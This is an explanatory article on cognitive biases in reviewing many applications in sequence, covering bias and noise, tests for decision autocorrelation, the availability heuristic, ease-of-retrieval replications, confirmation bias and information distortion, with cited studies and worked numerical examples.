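# Cognitive Biases in Reviewing Many Applications in Sequence

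## What makes judging a long run of applications hard, and how can bias be detected?

Admissions officers, recruiters, grant reviewers and asylum judges assess many cases one after another to decide who gets a place, a job, money or protection. Each applicant should get the verdict their own file deserves, but the verdict also depends on what the reviewer happens to remember, the impression the first page made, and who came just before. A cognitive bias is a tendency to err in a consistent direction because of how the mind handles information. Researchers study which biases arise when people review cases in sequence, how large those biases are and what reduces them.

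### One reviewer, 200 applications

A reviewer might score 200 scholarship applications from 1 to 10 and pass everyone with an 8 or more. She has no answer key to show her that a 6 should have been an 8, and she never finds out how the applicants she rejected would have done. By the 120th file she cannot keep the first 119 in mind, so she judges what an 8 looks like from a few cases she remembers and whatever she read in the last hour.

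Reviewers will always lack a correct score to compare theirs with. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 published experiments on scientific peer review and argues that nobody can fully know a submission's quality when reviewers assess it. Reviewers predict quality from indirect signs such as method and coherence, even when the work is already finished. The paper also concludes that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable submissions than at ranking the good ones. If that carries over to scholarships, a cut-off at 8 falls among the good applications that are hardest to tell apart.

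Reviewers with many applications to read rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, instead of judging whether an applicant will finish the degree, a reviewer judges whether the applicant resembles someone who did. With the availability heuristic, people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so one memorable dropout can influence a reviewer more than fifty graduates the reviewer barely remembers. Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in a way that favours an existing view. Anchoring leaves a final estimate too close to a number seen or produced earlier, such as a previous reader's 5 in the margin. The contrast effect means that a candidate scores lower after a strong candidate and higher after a weak one.

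Selection scores are usually evaluated by their validity, the correlation between a score and a later measure of performance. A validity of 0 means that the scores are useless as predictions, and 1 means that they predict perfectly. In personnel selection, the scores human judges give have an average validity of about 0.28, according to a figure from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, quoted in *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023). At that level, if one picks two candidates at random, the one the judges rated higher turns out to be the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores carry real information, but not much, and an irrelevant influence can easily outweigh it.

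### Bias and noise

Errors come in two kinds, bias and noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate them in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, which shows bias, a consistent error in one direction. Another team's shots scatter all over the target, which shows noise. In reviewing, noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case.

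Both add to the total error, and a small example shows how. Suppose an applicant deserves a 7, and four reviewers give 6, 8, 8 and 10. The average score is 8, so the bias is +1. The four scores miss the right answer by −1, +1, +1 and +3. Square those misses and average them, and the mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3. Now measure the scatter around the reviewers' own average of 8. The deviations are −2, 0, 0 and +2, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2. Then

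mean squared error = bias² + variance, or 3 = 1² + 2.

This always holds because every miss is the bias plus a deviation from the average, and the deviations add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel when the misses are squared and summed. The next table starts from the same four scores and removes one kind of error at a time.

| | Scores | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Scores of 8 or more |
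|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 8, 8, 10 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Bias removed | 5, 7, 7, 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Noise removed | 8, 8, 8, 8 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 4 |

The last column shows a limit of the formula. Removing the noise cuts the squared error most, yet every reviewer now passes an applicant who deserved a 7. Squared error measures the accuracy of scores, and a cut-off can turn a small consistent bias into the wrong decision every time. If the reviewers took the top twenty instead, and every applicant had received the same extra point, the bias would not change who was chosen.

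Noise is much easier to detect than bias in this sense, because measuring it doesn't require a right answer. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman described to Nesterak a "noise audit", in which several people who do the same job judge the same realistic case and their answers are compared. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the audit showed a difference of about 55%. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, ran a similar test in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same submissions to two independent committees. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, reports that 49.5% of the papers one committee accepted in 2014 were not accepted by the other, and that the figure in 2021 was 50.6%.

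A reviewer working alone can check her own consistency by putting a few early files back into the pile and judging them again. This works only if she doesn't recognise them. Hai-Jew quotes the book's observation that people who recognise a problem tend to repeat their earlier answer.

Whether a harsh reviewer counts as biased or noisy depends on whether one looks at that reviewer alone or at the whole group. Arbuzov splits a score into the applicant's true quality, a lasting preference that the reviewer carries from file to file, and occasion noise, which varies with each judgement. A reviewer who always marks a point low is biased when her scores are considered alone. For a foundation with thirty reviewers, some harsh and some lenient, the differences between them are noise, because an applicant's result depends on who reviews the file. Some disagreement is also useful. Boudreau points out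 that specialists notice different things in the same submission, so a gap between two scores may reflect different knowledge rather than error.

### When earlier files should matter

A reviewer starts without knowing whether this year's pool is strong. She learns this from the first few dozen files, and she ought to use it rather than judge each file in isolation. Arbuzov simulated choosing 10 people from 100 when the average quality of the pool drifts unnoticed. Taking the ten highest scores captured 96% of the quality that an all-knowing chooser would have got, whatever the drift. A bar set in advance did worse, falling from 85% to 64%, mostly because places went unfilled. A reviewer with a fixed cut-off of 8 is also using a bar set in advance, unless she adjusts what an 8 means as she learns about the pool.

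This kind of learning can be recognised because each new file should matter less than the one before. If a reviewer keeps a running average and her first nine files average 6, a 9 for the tenth raises the average to 6.3. If her first 99 files average 6, a 9 for the hundredth raises it only to 6.03. Late in the pile, then, the file she has just read should barely affect her next score, and should affect it no more than a file she read two days earlier. If her 101st score drops noticeably because the 100th applicant was brilliant, the drop does not come from learning about the pool.

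All this depends on the order being random. If files arrive sorted by school, each one gives some information about the next, and a sensible reviewer may use it. After a shuffle, chance decides which file came before, so once the reviewer knows the pool, any influence from the previous file is error. Early in the pile, reasonable learning and overreaction are hard to tell apart. Rao and Hastie, in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, propose that people's expectations about the next case depend on how they think the sequence is generated and how firmly they believe in a base rate. A novice who is unsure of the base rate will therefore probably react more to recent cases, and some of that reaction is justified.

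### The random-order test

Random order makes it possible to detect one family of errors without knowing what any applicant deserved. If the files come in random order and the reviewer judges each on its merits, her last decision should not predict her next one, once one allows for how often she says yes. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, built their study of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires on this idea. Write Y(t) = 1 if decision number t is a yes and 0 if it is a no, and fit

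Y(t) = b0 + b1 · Y(t−1).

The chance of a yes after a no is b0, and b1, the autocorrelation of decisions, is the change in that chance when the previous decision was a yes instead. For an unbiased reviewer facing a random order, b1 should be about zero. Chen and colleagues found it below zero in all three occupations, and Radbruch and Schiprowski's *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* found the same among interviewers for study grants and consulting jobs.

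Chen and colleagues also convert b1 into a share of decisions reversed. Let a be the reviewer's overall share of yeses, and assume that it would have been the same without the bias. In the long run a = b0 / (1 − b1). After a no, the chance of a yes is too high by b0 − a, which works out at |b1| · a when b1 is negative. After a yes it is too low by |b1| · (1 − a). Noes make up a share 1 − a of the previous decisions and yeses a share a, so the two parts are equal and add up to

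share reversed = 2 |b1| a (1 − a).

Suppose 80 of the 200 applicants are accepted, so a = 0.4, and b1 = −0.10. Then b0 = 0.44, and an applicant has a 44% chance of acceptance after a rejection and a 34% chance after an acceptance. The share of decisions reversed is 2 × 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048, or 4.8%, which is nine or ten applicants. About half of them are accepted because of the bias, and half are rejected because of it. The total stays at 80, so a manager who watched only the acceptance rate would not notice the bias.

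Some reversals correct a decision that the reviewer would have gotten wrong on the merits, so the share of decisions reversed overstates the harm. Chen and colleagues correct for this. If R is the share of decisions reversed and c is the share of decisions that are correct, the net share of mistakes caused by the dependence is (2c − 1)R / (1 − 2R). For a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, a 4.8% reversal rate means extra mistakes in about 2.1% of decisions.

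The test detects only bias that depends on the previous decision, so a reviewer who marks down every applicant from one town, regardless of order, can have a b1 of zero. A negative b1 also doesn't identify the cause, since it can come from a contrast effect or from a belief that a third yes in a row must be wrong. To partly separate out learning, Chen and colleagues held constant the number of yeses among a decision-maker's last few decisions and checked whether the latest one still mattered. Someone learning where to set the bar should respond to the count and give the most recent case no special weight. The latest decision still mattered among the judges and umpires, but the loan data were too limited to show it.

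### Where the test breaks

Sorting the files by quality distorts the estimate of b1. If an assistant puts the stronger files first, an unbiased reviewer might say yes to 60% of the first hundred and 20% of the second. A yes then tends to come from the strong half, where another yes is likely. The chance of a yes is 50% after a yes and 33% after a no, so b1 is about +0.17 even though she is unbiased. If she had a real b1 of −0.10 within each half, the whole pile would still show about +0.08, hiding the bias. Alternating strong and weak files would instead push b1 down and make an unbiased reviewer look biased. Chen and colleagues argue that most departures from random order are slow trends, which push b1 up, so a negative estimate if anything understates the bias.

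Differences in leniency between reviewers distort b1 in the same way. If one reviewer accepts 60% of applications and another accepts 20%, pooling their decisions again gives a b1 of +0.17, because a yes makes it more likely that the pile belongs to the lenient reviewer. Real gaps can be much wider. Over the same four years in the New York immigration court, two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases and three others in more than 80%.

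Subtracting each reviewer's own average is the obvious fix, but in short runs it pushes b1 too far down. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) worked out why. In a randomly ordered run of n decisions with k yeses, the expected share of yeses among the decisions that follow a yes is (k − 1)/(n − 1), because a yes cannot follow itself. With four yeses in a day of ten interviews, that is 3/9, or 33%, against a true rate of 40%. The expected gap between decisions after a yes and decisions after a no is −1/(n − 1), here −0.11, even for a reviewer with no bias. Averaging over a hundred such days does not shrink the gap, but in a run of 200 decisions it is only −0.005. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in their main estimates by controlling for each person's recent decisions and their average over all cases except the current one.

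Permutation tests are another way around this problem. The test randomly reorders the reviewer's actual decisions thousands of times, computes the gap each time, and checks whether the real gap stands out. The shuffled runs have the same length and number of yeses as the real one, so they share its downward tilt and the comparison is fair. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) studies these tests, mainly for basketball shooting, and finds that four controlled experiments were too small to detect plausible amounts of streakiness.

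A single scholarship pile has the same problem. With 200 decisions, the standard error of b1 is roughly 0.07, so even if the true b1 is zero, about one pile in six will give an estimate at least 0.10 away from zero. An 80% chance of detecting a true b1 of −0.10 at the usual 5% threshold requires close to 800 decisions by reviewers of the same kind. A foundation can run this test on its whole staff or on several years of one person's work, but a reviewer who checks her own 200 scores will usually learn very little.

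## How do easily remembered cases distort judgement?

A reviewer judging how applicants like the current one usually turn out will mostly consult her memory. The cases she recalls are rarely a random sample of her past experience, but if she relies on the availability heuristic, she treats them as a fair guide. The best way to help her judge accurately depends on whether she goes by the cases she recalls or by how easily they came to mind, and psychologists have argued about that for decades.

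### The 1973 experiments

In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman argued that ease of recall is a useful clue to how common something is, because people usually recall examples of common things faster than examples of rare ones. People can also estimate in advance how many examples they will recall. In one study, participants had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as four-legged animals or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guess correlated 0.93 with the number people listed. Judgements go wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

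Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has about twice as many words with K third as words starting with K. Yet 105 of the 152 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate favoured it by two to one for every letter. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people finding it much easier to search their memory for words by first letter than by third.

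In another experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names, for example 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and then judged whether the list held more men or more women. Of 99 listeners, 80 picked the sex with the famous names, although it was the smaller group. Other listeners wrote down as many names as they could, and on average remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others.

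People can also remember a link between two things that rarely go together. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments by Chapman and Chapman, who showed novices psychological test material alongside diagnoses of invented patients. The novices greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients drew peculiar eyes, presumably because people already connect suspicion with eyes. Such errors persisted even when the material showed the opposite relationship. A reviewer who associates gaps in a CV with unreliability might remember seeing the two together more often than she did.

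The letter result has held up in replication. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the task with students and online volunteers. About 2,900 people leaned towards the first position by half a standard deviation, according to *Availability*, an entry in FORRT's online register of replications.

The explanation is less secure. Twelve of the 20 consonants in English are more common in first place, and Tversky and Kahneman tested five that are not. Someone who knew only this general pattern could get all five wrong without trying to recall any words. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, therefore tested German speakers on a wider set of letters, including vowels, and asked about first and second place. Students given ten seconds to write down words typically produced at least as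 many with the letter first as with it second. This held for every letter, even C, which in German is in second place about nine times out of ten. If people judged by the words they could produce, they should never have favoured the second position. But their judgements mostly followed the true proportions, except that they overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones.

So people can judge fairly well how often something happens if they see it constantly. But most reviewers read thousands of files and learn what happened to very few of the applicants. If their estimates are also pulled towards the middle, they will overestimate rare outcomes such as dropping out, even when no particular dropout is memorable.

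### The examples or the ease of recalling them?

The error in the famous-names experiment has two possible explanations. About 59% of the names people recalled were famous, compared with 49% of the names on the list, so someone who counted the names she remembered would give the wrong answer. She might instead have relied on the feeling that the famous names came to mind quickly.

Recalling more past students gives a reviewer a better sample if she judges by what she recalls. But if she judges by how easily examples come to mind, trying to recall more could mislead her, because struggling to name twelve successful students from a certain college might convince her that they are rare.

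Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested whether people judge by what they remember or by how easily they remember it. They asked students to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Most people can easily think of six examples but find twelve hard. Listing twelve assertive acts should therefore make students feel more assertive than listing six if they judge by what they remember, and less assertive if they judge by ease.

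In a third experiment, the students wrote while listening to meditation music, which the experimenters said would help them recall either assertive or insecure moments. Some students could therefore attribute how the task felt to the music. For example, a student who easily found six assertive examples could credit the music if she believed it helped with assertive memories. The table gives average self-ratings, with higher numbers meaning more assertive. The scale ran to 10 in the first experiment and to 9 in the others.

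| Experiment | 6 assertive examples | 12 assertive examples | 6 unassertive examples | 12 unassertive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 40 students | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Second, 158 students | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Third, 78 students: music did not explain the feeling | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Third: music did explain the feeling | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

In the first three rows, students rated themselves as less assertive after listing more assertive acts, which fits the ease explanation. When they could attribute the feeling to the music, the pattern reversed and the extra examples seemed to raise their ratings. But the first and third experiments had only about ten students per cell, and the key result in the first narrowly missed statistical significance.

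*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 263 studies from 142 papers. When the judgement was directly about what people had recalled, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and the judgement was 0.25, or roughly half a standard deviation between the groups. Studies with weak results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the method. How easy people said the task had felt accounted for between a third and a half of the effect. The effect was also smaller among people with expertise or firm opinions.

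Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blog post that reanalyses the same data, argues that these corrections were too small. Seven of the data points came from samples of fewer than ten people and strongly influenced the result. Six of those came from a single dissertation, which split 198 children into tiny subgroups. Weighting the studies by sample size reduced the corrected effect to about zero. A new analysis of 128 published tests also gave an estimate near zero. Of those tests, 83% reported a significant result, but the post estimates that the figure would have been only about 8% if researchers had published every test they ran.

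Large replications also cast doubt on the ease-of-retrieval effect. Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, tested seven well-known effects on representative samples of American adults. They found six, though smaller than in past studies of students, but not the ease-of-retrieval effect. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and also ran three studies of eyewitness confidence. The manipulation changed how hard the task felt in three of the four studies, as intended, but did not change the ratings in any of the four.

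Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, found the same in two preregistered experiments with 392 people, who recalled words they had seen beside brand logos and then rated the brands. The words did have a stronger effect on the ratings of those who said that recall felt easy, but this could be because people who had learned the words well both recalled them easily and held firmer opinions of the brands.

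The large, preregistered studies deserve more weight than the many small ones, so the content of the cases people recall probably affects their judgement more than how easily they recall them. A foundation that asks its reviewers to think of more past cases therefore has little reason to fear that this will backfire. Some doubt remains because, as Replication Index points out, a few of the stronger results for ease of recall concerned things people had no settled view of, such as how expensive a shop is, and a reviewer's opinion of an unfamiliar applicant is about as unsettled.

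### How similar cases crowd out the rest

*Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) models how people estimate probabilities from the memories that come to mind. One of its opening examples is the chance that a job applicant will be productive. In this model, a question acts as a cue, and people recall each past experience in proportion to how similar it is to that cue. The model also assumes that memories compete, so those that come to mind easily make others harder to recall, an effect called interference.

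Take a reviewer comparing two outcomes, dropping out and graduating. For each outcome, let

r = (total similarity to the cue of the cases with that outcome) / (total similarity to the cue of all cases).

This is the chance that a memory called up by the question actually fits it. After many recalls, her estimate of the chance of dropping out settles at

r(dropout) / [r(dropout) + r(graduate)].

Suppose she has followed 100 scholars, of whom 20 dropped out and 80 graduated. The dropouts' stories are much alike, since most ran out of money in the first year, while the graduates went off in all directions. On an invented scale, give each dropout a similarity of 0.8 to the idea of dropping out and each graduate 0.2. For the idea of graduating, give each graduate 0.4 and each dropout 0.2. Then

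r(dropout) = (20 × 0.8) / (20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2) = 16/32 = 0.50

r(graduate) = (80 × 0.4) / (80 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.2) = 32/36 = 0.89

and her estimate is 0.50 / 1.39, or 36%, when the true rate is 20%. If every memory were equally similar to both questions, the same formula would give exactly 20%. So the model can produce a large overestimate even though she has forgotten nobody and no single case is especially dramatic. It is enough for the dropouts to resemble one another.

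The wording of the question also matters, because in the model people overestimate an unlikely outcome when a question names it and neglect it when nothing brings it to mind. A form that asks "How likely is this applicant to drop out?" could therefore prompt more pessimistic answers than one that asks about the applicant's prospects. The same kind of recall may also cause contrast effects, when a candidate reminds the reviewer of similar ones and the reviewer uses them as a standard.

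### From word lists to application piles

None of the experiments described so far asked anyone to judge a batch of applications. Applying their results to reviewers is extrapolation, and the argument for doing so is stronger for some results than for others.

The distortion is probably strongest when a reviewer estimates a type of applicant's chance of success from the few she remembers. Suppose she recalls five past scholars from a college where 80% of scholars finish their degrees. Even if those five are a random sample, there is a 26% chance that at least two dropped out, which would make the college look much worse than it is.

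Vivid cases make the sample worse. In the famous-names experiment, people recalled 65% of the famous names and 42% of the others. If a reviewer remembered 65% of dropouts and 42% of graduates, a true dropout rate of 20% would look like 28%. Nobody measured this gap for scholars, so its size is a guess, but any tendency to remember failures better would make the dropout rate look too high. Whether or not her memory is biased, a foundation that keeps records can give her the completion rate for the whole programme, along with the number of scholars behind any figure for a single college.

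A recent failure might also carry too much weight. The closest field evidence comes from medicine, where doctors learn within hours how a decision turned out. Singh (2021), in *Heuristics in the Delivery Room*, used the electronic records of about 86,000 births. After a complication in either a vaginal delivery or a caesarean, the doctor became slightly more likely to choose the other method for the next patient, regardless of what that patient's condition called for.

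One bad outcome should hardly change the practice of a doctor who has delivered hundreds of babies, just as the hundredth file should barely move a running average. An easily recalled complication would explain a change in practice, but so would fear of being blamed twice in a row, and delivery records don't show the doctor's reasons.

Reviewers get their feedback much more slowly. News that a scholar has dropped out reaches a reviewer months or years after the decision, so it can't come from the batch she is reading, but it could arrive the week before she starts. Singh's result makes it plausible that she would then mark similar applicants down, but doesn't show by how much. A foundation could find out by randomly assigning half its reviewers to read a one-page account of a scholar who failed and the other half an account of one who did well, before everyone scores the same files. If the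 two groups score differently, the accounts caused the difference, and the foundation can measure it without knowing what any applicant deserved.

Reviewers can also distort the shortlist if they finish 200 files and then decide from memory which ones deserve a second look. The famous-names experiment is a fairly close parallel, since its listeners also judged a long list after hearing it. A file can stand out for being bad as well as good, so this doesn't simply favour flamboyant applicants. Solid, undramatic applicants are likely to lose out, and in a competitive pool they are often near the cut-off.

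Researchers studying performance appraisal have tested diaries as a way to help with this, because managers also rate people from memory long after the event. DeNisi, Robbins and Cafferty (1989), in *Organization of Information Used for Performance Appraisals*, had people watch recordings of others at work and varied whether and how the viewers kept a diary. Diaries organised by person helped raters recall what they had seen and rate it more accurately.

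In *Organization of Information in Memory and the Performance Appraisal Process*, DeNisi and Peters (1996) tested the idea in real workplaces. Supervisors who kept structured diaries, or who completed a structured recall exercise before rating, remembered more about their staff, gave less inflated ratings and distinguished more clearly between employees. These rating differences are only indirect signs of accuracy, because workplaces have no correct score to check ratings against.

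A supervisor also has a harder problem than a reviewer, because she has to remember months of someone's behaviour unless she wrote it down, whereas a reviewer can reread an application. Notes should therefore help a reviewer most when there are too many files to reopen, or when a committee discusses candidates without the papers in front of it. The diary studies suggest writing a few lines on every applicant, under that applicant's name, straight after reading the file. If a reviewer makes notes only on the files that impressed or annoyed her, they will leave out the same applicants she is likely to forget.

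## How does a first impression shape the reading of the rest of an application?

A reviewer often starts forming an opinion of an applicant on the first page, and confirmation bias can then affect the rest of her reading. She may look for evidence that fits her early opinion, for instance by asking questions that tend to confirm it. She may also interpret unclear evidence as fitting that opinion, or stop looking once she feels sure. The choice of questions matters mainly in interviews, but misreading evidence and stopping early can happen in any review.

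### Asking questions that fit a hunch

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, asked 58 students to plan an interview with a stranger. Some had to find out whether she was an extravert, and others whether she was an introvert. Each student chose 12 questions from a list of 26. The list included 11 questions that people would normally ask a known extravert, such as how she would liven up a party, and 10 that they would ask a known introvert, such as what she disliked about loud parties. Each group picked more of the questions that suited the trait it was testing for.

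In a follow-up, students who learned that only 7 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts still chose mostly extravert questions. When 30 students competed for a $25 prize for the most informative set of questions, only two chose equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

The questions also affected how the interviewees came across. After 40 students carried out their interviews, judges who didn't know what each interviewer was testing listened to recordings of only the answers. They rated people whose interviewers were testing for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than the others. Someone asked how she would liven up a party has to describe outgoing behavior, which makes her sound outgoing.

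A leading question can also influence the other interviewers on a panel. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that listeners assume the questioner has a reason for asking. If one interviewer asks a candidate how she copes with missed deadlines, another may conclude that she misses them.

Snyder and Swann's list made biased choices easy, because many of its questions took the trait for granted. Trope and Bassok (1982) offered people questions that varied in how well the answers would separate the two types. People mostly preferred the questions that separated them best, and showed little preference for questions that merely fitted the hypothesis. So people can recognise a good question when the list contains one, but an interviewer who makes up her own questions has no list to choose from.

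A question helps distinguish good candidates from others if the two groups would answer it differently. Suppose 95% of good organisers and 80% of other candidates would say yes to "Have you ever organised an event?" A yes is only 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19 times as likely from a good organiser, while a no is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 times as likely. A yes should therefore barely change the interviewer's mind, while a no should change it a lot. If she asks five such questions and the answers are independent, five yeses should move her from even odds to only about 70%. Sacchi et al. (2014), in *Asymmetry and Impression Formation*, studied how people weigh answers when a yes and a no differ in strength as evidence, and note that interviewers generally ask about features they already expect to find. An interviewer who treats every yes as strong evidence will soon feel certain about a candidate, even though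 most other candidates would have given the same answers.

Looking where you expect to find something is not always a mistake, though. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this a positive test strategy and show that it is often the quickest way to discover that a belief is wrong. Suppose a share s of applicants would become outstanding scholars and the reviewer selects the same share. If a fraction m of those she rejects would have been outstanding, then the fraction of her selections who turn out not to be is

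m(1 − s) / s.

With 200 applicants, s = 0.2 and m = 0.10, she selects 40 and rejects 160, with 16 mistakes in each group, so this fraction is 0.40. Checking a selected applicant finds a mistake 40% of the time, while checking a rejected applicant finds one only 10% of the time. Klayman and Ha give the example of a personnel director who worries more about hiring someone incompetent than about missing someone good. Following up only on the people hired suits that director well, but it can't uncover the 16 good applicants who were turned away, and a scholarship foundation has more reason to care about those.

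### Bending unclear evidence

People who are still deciding also judge new information as more favourable to their current favourite than it would otherwise seem, which psychologists call information distortion. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found it both in people who began with a preference and in people who developed one while deciding. Both groups distorted information more than people did after choosing, when they might want to justify their choice.

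Those experiments involved a choice between options, whereas a reviewer usually assesses one application at a time. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, tested that situation with scholarship applications. They asked 54 students to assess four applicants, one at a time, using six pieces of information: exam results, work experience, activities, letters, an interview and an essay. After reading each piece, the students rated it from 1 to 9 and reported which way they were leaning. Half then awarded or denied the scholarship, and half gave a merit score.

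| Task | Average rating of later items when the first leaning was unfavourable | Average rating of later items when it was favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Award or deny | 5.10 | 6.42 |
| Merit score | 4.77 | 6.61 |

The gap was at least as large among students who gave scores, so replacing a yes-or-no decision with a scale probably doesn't prevent the problem. But the table overstates the distortion because nobody assigned the first leanings. Generous students would have leaned favourably and also rated everything else highly, and applicants with good exam results may have had better letters.

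Bond and colleagues avoided this in another experiment by randomising the order. They asked 118 students to imagine buying a handheld organiser and described it in six parts, four of them neutral. Some students read about its useful functions first and its price, which was over their budget, fifth. The others read those two parts in the opposite order. On a nine-point scale, the four neutral parts scored 6.06 on average when the functions came first and 4.86 when the price did, and 48% of the first group chose to buy compared with 22% of the second. A difference that large, from order alone, would be enough to move many scholarship applicants across a cut-off.

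*Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews similar experiments on choices between flats, gambles, verdicts and diagnoses. Changing the order of information typically shifted the share of people choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points. People distorted information even when they were paid to be accurate, and even when two flats had identical descriptions of their interiors, which should have favoured neither. In *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, researchers stopped asking people about their leaning after every item, since the questions themselves might create the bias. This made no significant difference to the final choices of 223 people.

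The effect of order is less consistent among professionals. DeKay cites studies in which doctors distorted information about a diagnosis, but in their final judgements either gave early evidence no extra weight or gave late evidence more weight. DeKay suggests that the way the researchers grouped their questions may have caused this. The 20 to 30 points come largely from hypothetical choices and are a poor guide to what an experienced reviewer would do.

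One remedy in DeKay's review did eliminate distortion. Participants studied detailed descriptions of each attribute and its possible levels before choosing. A foundation could similarly have reviewers study examples of weak, average and strong letters before they open the first file, so that their standard for letters doesn't depend on the applicant.

### Hannah's test

Psychologists often illustrate confirmation bias with an experiment that Darley and Gross reported in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects* (1983). They showed Princeton students a film of a nine-year-old girl named Hannah. Some saw her in a wealthy suburb and learned that her parents were a lawyer and a writer. Others saw her in a poor urban area and learned that her parents were a meat packer and a seamstress. Half of each group then rated her ability immediately. The other half first watched her answer 25 test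 questions, getting some easy ones wrong and some hard ones right.

Students who hadn't seen the film of the test mostly placed Hannah close to her actual school grade, whatever her background. Those who had seen it rated the wealthy Hannah about one grade higher in mathematics than the poor Hannah, although the film was the same. Students who expected her to do well thought the test was harder and estimated that she had answered 94% of the easy questions correctly, while the others estimated 79%. They apparently used the test to support what they already suspected.

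This would be worrying for reviewers, because it suggests that more evidence can strengthen a prejudice. But each of the four main groups had only 15 students. According to a passage by Claire Lehmann quoted on Econlib, two attempts at exact replication found the opposite pattern, with people relying on the stereotype when they knew nothing else about the girl and dropping it when they saw her work. Lee Jussim's *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* also reports several failed replications of classic experiments on expectations, and concludes from meta-analyses that such effects are small or at best moderate.

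The evidence for information distortion is much stronger, since several research groups have found it after randomly assigning the order of information. An impressive or disappointing first page is therefore a bigger concern for reviewers than the sequence that Darley and Gross described. Knowing an applicant's background could still bias a reviewer, but reading the work may well reduce that bias.

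### When page one should change the reading of page two

A fair reviewer doesn't have to ignore page one when she reads page two. Suppose 30% of applicants are strong, and a strong applicant is four times as likely as any other to submit a first page this good. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds of being strong by four:

3/7 × 4 = 12/7, which is a probability of 63%.

On page two, the applicant writes that she "ran a project" for a charity, which could mean that she led it or that she helped out. Suppose that strong applicants and others are equally likely to write this, but that 60% of the strong ones who write it led the project, compared with 20% of the others. Before page one, when the chance that she is strong is 30%, the chance that she led the project is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32%. After page one, when the chance that she is strong is 63%, it is 0.63 × 0.6 + 0.37 × 0.2 = 45%, so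 the reviewer is right to think better of the project because the first page was good.

However, the line itself is no evidence of whether the applicant is strong, because both kinds of applicant are equally likely to write it, so the probability should stay at 63%. If she gives the project a higher mark because of page one, and then adds that mark to the mark for page one, she has counted page one twice. In the extreme case, she treats it as a fact that the applicant led the project, which multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and raises the probability to 84%. If a referee confirmed that the applicant had led it, 84% would be correct, because she would have new information.

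The reviewer can also count the same evidence twice, even if she reads every page correctly. Suppose page one shows excellent grades, and a teacher who knows only those grades praises them in a letter. The letter adds no evidence, but if she treats it as separate evidence of equal strength, she will reach odds of 48/7, or 87%. To avoid both errors, she can mark each page as if she knew nothing else about the applicant, then check whether any two pages rest on the same fact before combining the marks.

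### Deciding before the end

A reviewer who feels sure early may also stop gathering evidence. Dougherty, Turban and Callender (1994) studied recordings of real job interviews in which the interviewers had already formed an impression from application forms and test scores. When that impression was good, interviewers were warmer, spent more effort selling the company and gathered less information from the candidate. The study involved only a few interviewers, and first impressions were not randomly assigned. Some interviewers may also have been right to ask less, if they had already learned enough from the test scores.

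Stopping early can be efficient. Suppose that half of all applicants deserve a place and that each section of a file points to the right decision 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the first two sections agree, they are right 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of the time. Reading five sections and going with the majority is also right 84% of the time. A reviewer who stops after two sections that agree therefore loses little accuracy, provided she reads the second one fairly.

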